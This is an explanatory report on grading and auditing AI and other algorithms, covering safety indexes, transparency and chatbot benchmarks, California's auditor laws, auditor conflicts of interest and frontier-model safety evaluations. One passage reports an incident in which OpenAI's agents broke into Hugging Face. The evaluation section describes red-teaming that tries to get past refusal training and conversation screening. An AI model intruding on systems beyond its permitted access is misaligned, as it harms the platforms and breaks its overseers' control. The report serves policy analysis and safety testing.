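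The algo-score counts tasks because there is no agreed unit for the harm an algorithm does. Energy labels have the watt. Under one formula that Galdon Clavell quotes, a lamp belongs in class A if its power P, in watts, satisfies

P ≤ 0.24√Φ + 0.0103Φ

where Φ is its light output in lumens. A lamp that gives 800 lumens can therefore draw up to about 15 watts, and any competent laboratory could check whether it does. Fairness has no such unit. COMPAS was fair by one measure and unfair by another, and no instrument can settle which measure should count.

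Counting tasks avoids that dispute, but it doesn't measure how well a system works. Suppose two lenders each commission a yearly bias audit, and one has an impact ratio of 0.95 and the other 0.60. Both get credit for completing the audit. Amsterdam's Smart Check failed its pilot, though its careful preparation would probably have earned it a high grade. A buyer can use a grade for completed tasks to spot a developer that has tested nothing, but not to tell which of two diligent developers has the better product.

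### Averages and minimum rules

Any scheme that covers several qualities also needs a rule for combining them. Nutri-Score, the European food label, lets good qualities cancel out bad ones. A food gains points for sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories and loses points for qualities such as fibre, protein and fruit content. A lower total is better. A cereal with 12 bad points and 8 good ones scores the same as one with 4 bad points and no good ones. Galdon Clavell rejects this approach for AI because many people would find it unacceptable for good practices to make up for bad ones. The AI ethics label used minimum requirements instead.

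The table compares the two rules for three invented systems, each rated from 0 to 5. Under the minimum rule, a system's overall rating is its lowest individual rating.

| System | Transparency | Privacy | Fairness | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 3, system A passes if it is graded on its average score but fails if it is graded on its lowest. Averaging lets a developer raise its grade by improving whatever is easiest to improve, often documentation. System A could treat one group of applicants terribly and still get the same grade as system B. Doubling the weight of fairness would lower A's average only to 2.5.

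A minimum rule rewards a developer for fixing its worst fault, but gives it no credit for anything else. It rates A and C the same, although A is clearly the better system, and C's developer would gain nothing by improving only its privacy protection. Minimum rules are also more sensitive to mistakes in measurement. Suppose a label covers six values and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound system. If the errors are independent, the chance that a sound system fails at least one test is

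1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

A sensible label would set minimum standards for the few faults that nothing should offset, such as serious discrimination, and average the scores for everything else. Canada's mitigation score has no such minimums.

### What restaurant grades changed

No one has used algorithm labels widely enough to show whether they work. The best-known evidence that letter grades change behaviour comes from restaurants in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

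In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the change using every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, tax records of each restaurant's quarterly revenue, and hospital admissions across California. They reported three effects.

1. Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
2. Diners began to respond to hygiene. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue had nothing to do with its inspection score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.
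3. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

The fall in illness mattered most, because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business. If fewer people were falling ill, kitchens must have become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

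Ho and his colleagues then showed that the illness result does not hold up. The original study relied on a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one place with the change somewhere else over the same period:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. This comparison works only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the grades. Ho and colleagues examined hospital data going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. They found that contaminated eggs had caused one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the grades were introduced. The outbreak hit Southern California much harder than the north, so illness in Los Angeles was already falling back to normal, while the north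 had much less to recover from.

Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 12.0 in Orange County. Put into the formula, these figures give

(16.1 − 20.0) − (12.0 − 20.3) = +4.4

so Los Angeles did worse than its neighbour in the year it introduced grades. One county and one disease can't settle the matter, but a broader test gave a similar answer. The researchers ran the original model again, pretending that the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy. The model still credited the imaginary grades with cutting hospital admissions by about 24%, against 27% for the real ones in Los Angeles.

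Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They concede that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Restaurant chains might well have cleaned up all their kitchens at once, but this spillover would have had to be about as large as the effect in Los Angeles, and it can't explain why salmonella began falling before 1998. The egg outbreak explains both the similar fall in neighbouring counties and the fall before 1998.

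Grades may still affect health. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues warn that better designs would miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions.

The re-analysis did not examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But without the illness result, there is much less reason to think that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by New York's inspectors.

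Diners do seem to respond to warnings they see at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco. Posting the scores cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others, and a prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get another.

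The restaurant evidence suggests that businesses will work for a better grade if customers act on it. Whether the public benefits depends on how closely the grade tracks harm. An algorithm label that counts documents tracks harm much less closely than a kitchen inspection does.

### The AI Safety Index

The most prominent letter grades in AI are for companies rather than products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI developers since November 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies.

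The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven unpaid outside experts then grade each company in the domains they know best, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on), averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. The last column below shows each company's grade under a minimum rule, which uses only the grade from its worst domain.

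| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Under a minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

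Every company received its lowest or joint-lowest grade in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for this. Anthropic received a D+ in this domain, but its overall grade is much higher because it earned a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance. For a reader who cares mainly about losing control of advanced AI, the existential safety grade is more useful than the average.

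OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage of the index lists its grade as a C+. OpenAI would reach 2.3 by gaining 0.12 points in a single domain, which is less than half the gap between a C and a C+. It could probably do that by publishing more about its models, without making any of them safer.

Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, and because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers' freedom to choose weights also led to uneven treatment. For example, several companies now seek military contracts, but reviewers explicitly weighed this only in Anthropic's case.

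The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Outsiders mostly can't observe practices such as protecting a model's files from theft, so the index leaves them out.

Some indicators also measure cooperation or agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company could run an excellent safety programme and still reject that statement. The effect on the overall score is probably small because that domain has ten indicators, but dropping the endorsement item would make the index more credible.

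### Grades for openness and for chatbot answers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and measures only how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check 100 indicators, such as whether a developer reveals the wages it pays for data labelling, and add up the points. Disclosure is easier to check than an expert's opinion of a company's safety strategy, since the information is either public or not. But a developer could get full marks for disclosing that its model is dangerous.

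*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) covers 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers had to compile the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Anthropic's best grade in the AI Safety Index was for sharing information, so two ratings of openness can measure quite different things.

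AILuminate, a benchmark launched in December 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, grades the models themselves. It sends a chatbot about 12,000 hidden prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and bad medical or legal advice. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The chatbot's grade depends mostly on how its number of unacceptable answers compares with that of a reference system built from freely available models.

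| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very good | Under half the reference system's rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | Over 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

The graders have a unit of measurement, the share of unacceptable answers, because they consider only one kind of failure. Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass. But a grade of "good" means only that a system is about as safe as the reference system, which may not be safe enough for a child or a patient. The grade also doesn't cover how a system scores people. A chatbot graded "very good" could still favor one sex when an employer uses it to rank job applicants.

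A newer tracker compares how models behave as autonomous agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences between leading models, with the worst results among those whose weights anyone can download. Comparing models is more useful to a buyer than grading companies, since one company may sell both a safe model and an unsafe one.

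### Did AI companies respond?

The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. The clearest sign of an effect is that companies have released more information. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies took part in the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition, which he calls a win for transparency. Five of nine did so again in 2026. OpenAI's answers revealed that outside testing of a model had finished only after the model was broadly used inside the company, a useful detail that a company would not normally advertise.

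The Transparency Index had a larger effect at first. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 six months later, when the researchers repeated the exercise with the same indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes much of the rise to developers disclosing new information during the process, on about 17 indicators each. Part of the rest may come from a change in the companies covered, whose number grew from 10 to 14.

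FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) reports that the average has since fallen to 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. These changes would have lowered the average somewhat even if no company had withdrawn anything, so FoxxeLabs goes too far in presenting the drop as proof that leading companies are hiding more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which looked at how 13 organisations document the effects of their models, also found uneven progress and warns that companies increasingly share such information only in private.

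There is much less evidence that grades change what companies do when the change is expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got a B− for its safety framework, the highest of any company, and kept its overall C+, so the grades put little pressure on it to keep a major promise.

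The best evidence that grades change what developers do is Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But five companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so Meta may have been responding to the law rather than to its grade. Meta also gained one of those two places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Before the experts began grading, xAI had failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, perhaps because a company that expects a low grade has little to gain from helping its graders.

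These comparisons can't show what the companies would have done without grades, and they might have retreated further. Still, the pattern resembles the restaurant evidence. Companies respond when a better grade is easy to get, and disclosure is usually easier than delaying a product.

### When the person scored cannot choose

At the Brookings event, John Breyault of the National Consumers League objected to Turner Lee's plan because labels were designed for shoppers, and people scored by a lender or an employer don't choose the algorithm. A shopper can pick the fridge with the Energy Star mark, he said, but a defendant can't ask to be sentenced with a better-rated algorithm, or without one. People often don't know that software is involved. A Los Angeles diner who saw a C in the window could eat elsewhere, but a job applicant who saw a C beside an application form could avoid the algorithm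 only by giving up the chance at the job.

The objection defeats a label that relies on the people being scored, but it is weaker where users choose the system, as they do with chatbots. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran a proposal for voluntary ratings modelled on American film ratings, with categories such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Parents could use these ratings to choose a chatbot. Outside evaluators would test the products, and state attorneys general would pursue companies that misrepresented their ratings.

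The proposal's weak point is that it is voluntary. A chatbot developer that expected a poor rating could avoid the test altogether, and parents might not notice the missing label. In theory, a voluntary system should still work, because if good products display their ratings, customers will assume the worst about a product without one. Jin and Leslie did find only small differences between restaurants that had to post their grades and restaurants that could choose, though they caution that owners may have expected posting to become compulsory. But those restaurants had already been inspected, whether or not they posted the result. New York's employers could similarly keep quiet, and very few published an audit.

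For scores used in hiring, lending and welfare, the customer is the organisation that buys the software. It can use a grade even if applicants can't, but it needs a reason to care. An employer doesn't suffer when its software wrongly rejects a good applicant it never meets, so it may prefer a cheap tool with a D for fairness to an expensive one with an A. Liability can change that preference. Suppose the better tool costs $50,000 more a year, and a discrimination suit would cost the employer $2 million. The better tool is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of such a suit by more than 2.5 percentage points.

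Governments can create the incentive through their own purchasing. Breyault suggested that public bodies should buy only AI that meets an agreed standard. This would work particularly well for welfare scores, because the government is often the only customer. Turner Lee said that agencies tend to discover a system's faults after they have bought it.

Breyault preferred the model of the safety mark from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods for hazards such as fire. Hardly anyone looks for the mark on a coffee maker, but it works because building codes and insurers often require it, so unsafe products struggle to reach the shops. He would apply the same approach to high-risk algorithms and leave Energy Star-style labels for the rest. This is much better for a loan applicant than a label, because it protects her even if she doesn't know the software exists. The approach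 needs a minimum standard rather than an average, because an average could let a product's strengths offset a serious hazard.

Investors and regulators could use grades for developers much as they use bond ratings. So far, most of the visible attention has come from the press. The web page for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists dozens of news outlets that covered past editions, but no regulator or investor that has tied a decision to a grade. Business buyers should be careful with the index because, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A hospital could reasonably ask a supplier with an F why it has no safety framework, but the hospital would still have to test the product.

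The Transparency Index may be more useful to legislators than to buyers. Its announcement, reposted by Writing Partners (2026), argues that repeated scoring shows which kinds of information companies keep withholding unless the law intervenes. A legislature could then require those disclosures and rely on reputational pressure for the rest. The index could serve this purpose even if no one chose a product because of its grade.

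Speakers at the Brookings event raised two practical problems. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, noted that a company that documents its system's weaknesses creates evidence that others can use against it in court. Fear of lawsuits can therefore make buyers want a grade but discourage developers from earning one honestly, which is a reason to make testing compulsory. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said that the US government did not have enough trained people to certify algorithms on a large scale. Turner Lee replied that sociologists, philosophers and lawyers could do part of the work. They could help decide which harms a grade should cover, but someone would still have to run the tests.

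## Who may audit AI, and who pays

The company being tested usually hires the person who runs the tests for its grade or bias audit. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about who may do this work. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert AI auditors, and AB 1405 will require auditors to register. Companies can still choose and pay their own auditors.

### What the two laws do

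The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. For example, California's No Robo Bosses Act requires human review of some dismissals, so an auditor who checks that an employer has a working review procedure would be doing a covered AI audit. Testing whether the software can tell good workers from bad ones probably wouldn't count, unless some state law requires that test.

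An earlier draft of SB 813 defined the audit as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final definition, an auditor could approve a company's procedures without learning how well its software works.

SB 813 creates a category of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) sets out how an auditor becomes an IVO.

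1. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements and selection criteria. It has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
2. An auditor applies, describing its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
3. The agency considers whether the auditor can assess risks, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.
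4. An IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.
5. The agency can suspend or end the designation, for instance because of misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

The 2028 deadline applies to the rules, so the first IVO may come later.

AB 1405 covers more auditors but has less demanding requirements. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must list the California laws they audit under and any certifications they hold. They must also describe their procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. They don't have to pass an exam or show a minimum amount of experience.

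Registered auditors may not audit systems they helped to build, and must keep their records for ten years. The people doing an audit may not negotiate for a job with the client until the audit is over. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no waiting period.

Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit, and SB 813 is explicit about this. A company that commissions one receives the auditor's report and need not publish it or send it to the state. The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint, and can remove the auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that the agency will receive few complaints, especially if outsiders never see the reports.

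Any requirement to have an audit must come from other laws. SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), and Illinois requires yearly audits of large frontier developers (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The important bill for automated scoring was AB 1018, which would have made developers of software for consequential decisions hire independent auditors but was still waiting for a Senate vote in July (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

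In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. WilmerHale, however, counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

### Who supported the laws and who opposed them

OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that the company would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, but that California can help set the rules in the meantime. He adds that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of that session's bills and reconsidered after a recent jump in its models' abilities.

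Anthropic backed the bills too, according to a Politico report cited in Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). In June it had proposed a more demanding plan, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, for developers of advanced models to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports and publish a review. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer.

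The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Workday and OpenAI, opposed both bills. BSA (2026) said the bills put "the cart before the horse" because national and international standards were still developing. In a letter about SB 813 later that August, BSA (2026) objected that California had not decided which uses of AI needed an audit. It also warned that the state might endorse auditors of very different quality, since the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independent check of their methods.

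BSA is right about qualifications. A hospital will assume that a state designation is evidence of competence, but whether it is will depend on criteria the agency has yet to write. The argument about timing is less convincing. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". If a state has to wait for qualified auditors before requiring audits, and has to require audits before defining who is qualified, it will never do either.

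BSA would rather have companies run risk-management programmes and carry out their own impact assessments. Colorado dropped those duties in May 2026. Reviving them would do some good, but companies would be judging themselves.

### Why it matters who pays

A client that chooses its auditor can punish a bad report by hiring someone else next year. Let V be the future fees an auditor expects from a client, and q the chance that an honest bad report loses the client. Let d be the chance that someone exposes a false pass, and L what exposure would cost the auditor. If money is all the auditor cares about, a false pass is the better choice when

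q × V > d × L

Suppose a client is worth $500,000 in future fees and has a 50% chance of leaving after a bad report. Giving a bad report therefore costs the auditor $250,000 on average. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $5 million, a false pass costs $100,000 on average. The auditor makes more money by lying as long as the chance of exposure is below 5%.

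Clients can also exploit honest auditors. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad system. A company that hires all three and shows only the best result gets a pass with probability

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

California's laws don't require a company to reveal earlier audits that went badly. In New York, some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

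An audited company can support its auditor with free services as well as cash. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An investigator who needs that much help from a company would find it hard to repeat the work if the company refused, though none of this shows that METR went easy on OpenAI.

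### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants used to choose and pay the auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They chose about half at random to have audits under new rules:

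- Plants no longer picked their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

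The old system had largely broken down. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill alone can't explain the false reports under the old one. Plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. In 2015 the regulator added random assignment to its audit rules.

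The experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks, because the researchers changed several things together. AI audits are also harder to check, because two experts can reasonably disagree about whether a company's risk controls are adequate, while two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Back-checks would suit a bias audit better, since a second auditor with the same applicant records should calculate the same impact ratio.

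Audits were also compulsory for Gujarat's plants. In a voluntary scheme, a Californian company that was assigned a strict auditor could cancel the audit, so assigning auditors at random would achieve little in California unless another law made the audit compulsory.

### Bond ratings before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came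 in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

The consequences were much worse for the complex securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in layers, and the safest layer usually gets the top rating, AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the size of the AAA layer in 916 CDOs with the size implied by a leading agency's own model. The agency had often made the AAA layer larger than its model supported, and CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down.

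These results don't prove that anyone sold a rating, since an agency might have had honest reasons to depart from its model. But the later downgrades suggest that the reasons were poor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required rating agencies to disclose more about their methods and track records and to keep their sales staff away from ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began examining the agencies every year. The Senate had also voted for a board that would choose the agency for each new structured security, instead of letting the issuer choose. In the final law, Congress asked the SEC to study the idea instead. The SEC never adopted it, so issuers still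 choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

Making rating agencies liable for their ratings worked out badly. The Dodd-Frank Act exposed agencies to lawsuits as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in its offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Because SEC rules required ratings in the documents for asset-backed bonds, sales of new asset-backed bonds stalled, and the SEC waived the requirement. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, found that after the act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, with no gain in accuracy. An AI auditor who fears lawsuits only for passing unsound systems likewise has a reason to fail sound ones.

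### Which remedies California adopted

| Remedy | Where governments tried or considered it | In California's two laws |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Gujarat; considered for US structured securities | No |
| Payment from a central fund | Gujarat | No |
| Back-checks | Gujarat | No; the agency may investigate after a complaint |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Gujarat | No |
| Liability for bad verdicts | US rating agencies | No new right to sue auditors |
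| Published methods | US rating agencies | Yes, but auditors may redact trade secrets |

California adopted a rule that lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial incentive to favor the company, but an IVO may still fear losing next year's contract. AB 1405 bars auditors with interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.

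The agency could partly close the gap, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards on independence. These might include a limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client. Such a limit wouldn't stop a company from choosing a lenient replacement, but an auditor would have less to lose by being honest. Paying auditors centrally would probably need a new law and a source of money.

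### How much an audit can prove

An honest auditor's verdict can still be worthless if the company shows her very little. Financial auditors deal with this by stating how much assurance they give. An accountant gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair only after a full audit. After a limited review, she reports only that nothing she saw suggested they were wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many colleagues, proposes a similar scale for companies that build frontier models. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

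- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the outside tests that leading developers already commission. The auditor has limited access and takes much of what the company says on trust.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more private information and looks at how the organisation works as well as at its models. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
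- **Levels 3 and 4** move towards continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's verdict deserves, whether the verdict is good or bad. An auditor could conclude with level 3 assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, or with level 1 assurance that they look fine, so a buyer needs to know both the verdict and the level. Level 1 may be enough for a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot usually refuses dangerous requests. It would be weak support for a developer's claim that no employee can steal its model, because a short test of the model can't show whether that is true.

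The same idea applies to automated scoring, though the levels were not designed for it. An auditor who receives a spreadsheet of selection rates from an employer can check the arithmetic. If she can also pull the records from the employer's system, she can see whether anyone left out inconvenient applicants.

AB 1405 requires audit reports to describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in her access. That is useful to the client, who is often the only reader. But the law gives auditors no right to information, whereas AB 1018 would have entitled them to what they reasonably needed. Two companies could both advertise a clean audit by a registered auditor, even if one audit took a week of reading policies and the other took months of testing. A published assurance level would let customers tell the two audits apart.

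### Do audits take the place of stronger rules?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits can entrench the companies they are meant to check. Large firms help define what a good audit is and can easily afford one. Lawmakers who have arranged for audits may also feel less need to ban harmful uses or limit the data companies collect.

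Audit costs are a heavier burden for small companies. A $200,000 audit would take 0.02% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $1 billion, but 10% for a start-up that earns $2 million. California's audits are voluntary, but BSA expects companies to buy them defensively because courts may consider them. Large customers might also start to require them. Public funding for small developers' audits would ease this burden and make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit.

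SB 813's history shows how an audit can displace a stronger rule. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists eight rounds of amendments between March 2025 and August 2026. In the first, the bill gave developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage if a state-approved private body of their choice had certified their AI. The next version softened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to disprove.

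Legislators dropped the presumption in January 2026. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A developer can show the court its audit, and the injured person can argue that the auditor saw too little or depended too heavily on the developer's money. That is a sensible weight to give a private auditor's judgment, and it answers the most serious part of AI Now's objection as far as the courts are concerned.

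The political objection is harder to assess. California's legislators cut audit requirements from bills on frontier models and companion chatbots before they passed SB 813, so the new laws can't have caused those cuts. Covered audits also can't replace other rules, since they only check compliance with duties that a law already imposes.

Bond ratings did the most damage where regulators relied on them instead of their own judgement. Bank capital rules, for example, treated highly rated securities as safe, so an inflated rating also weakened the regulation. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove such references to ratings from their rules. California could repeat the mistake if a later law treated an IVO's approval as proof of compliance while companies still chose and paid the IVO.

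## Safety evaluation of frontier models

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, and whether its safeguards hold. An auditor can study decisions a hiring tool has already made, but developers of frontier models can't wait to find out whether a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack, so they test for that ability before release. Developers run most of these evaluations themselves, under rules they wrote. Outside bodies repeat part of the work, and a few laws now require some of it.

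### From a threat to a system card

A typical evaluation has six steps.

1. Name a threat. The developer describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. Set a capability threshold. It decides in advance how able a model would have to be for the threat to become serious.
3. Test for the ability, with exam questions or practical tasks.
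4. Test the safeguards. Testers try to get harmful help despite the model's training to refuse and the separate software that screens conversations.
5. Decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.
6. Publish a system card, which reports the tests and their results, and keep watching the model in use.

The best tests in step 3 measure how much a model helps people. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes having novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it:

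uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 14 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. Even a careful, expensive trial could therefore leave a developer unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold.

A capability threshold is not a pass mark. A model that crosses it has not failed, but its developer has promised stronger safeguards.

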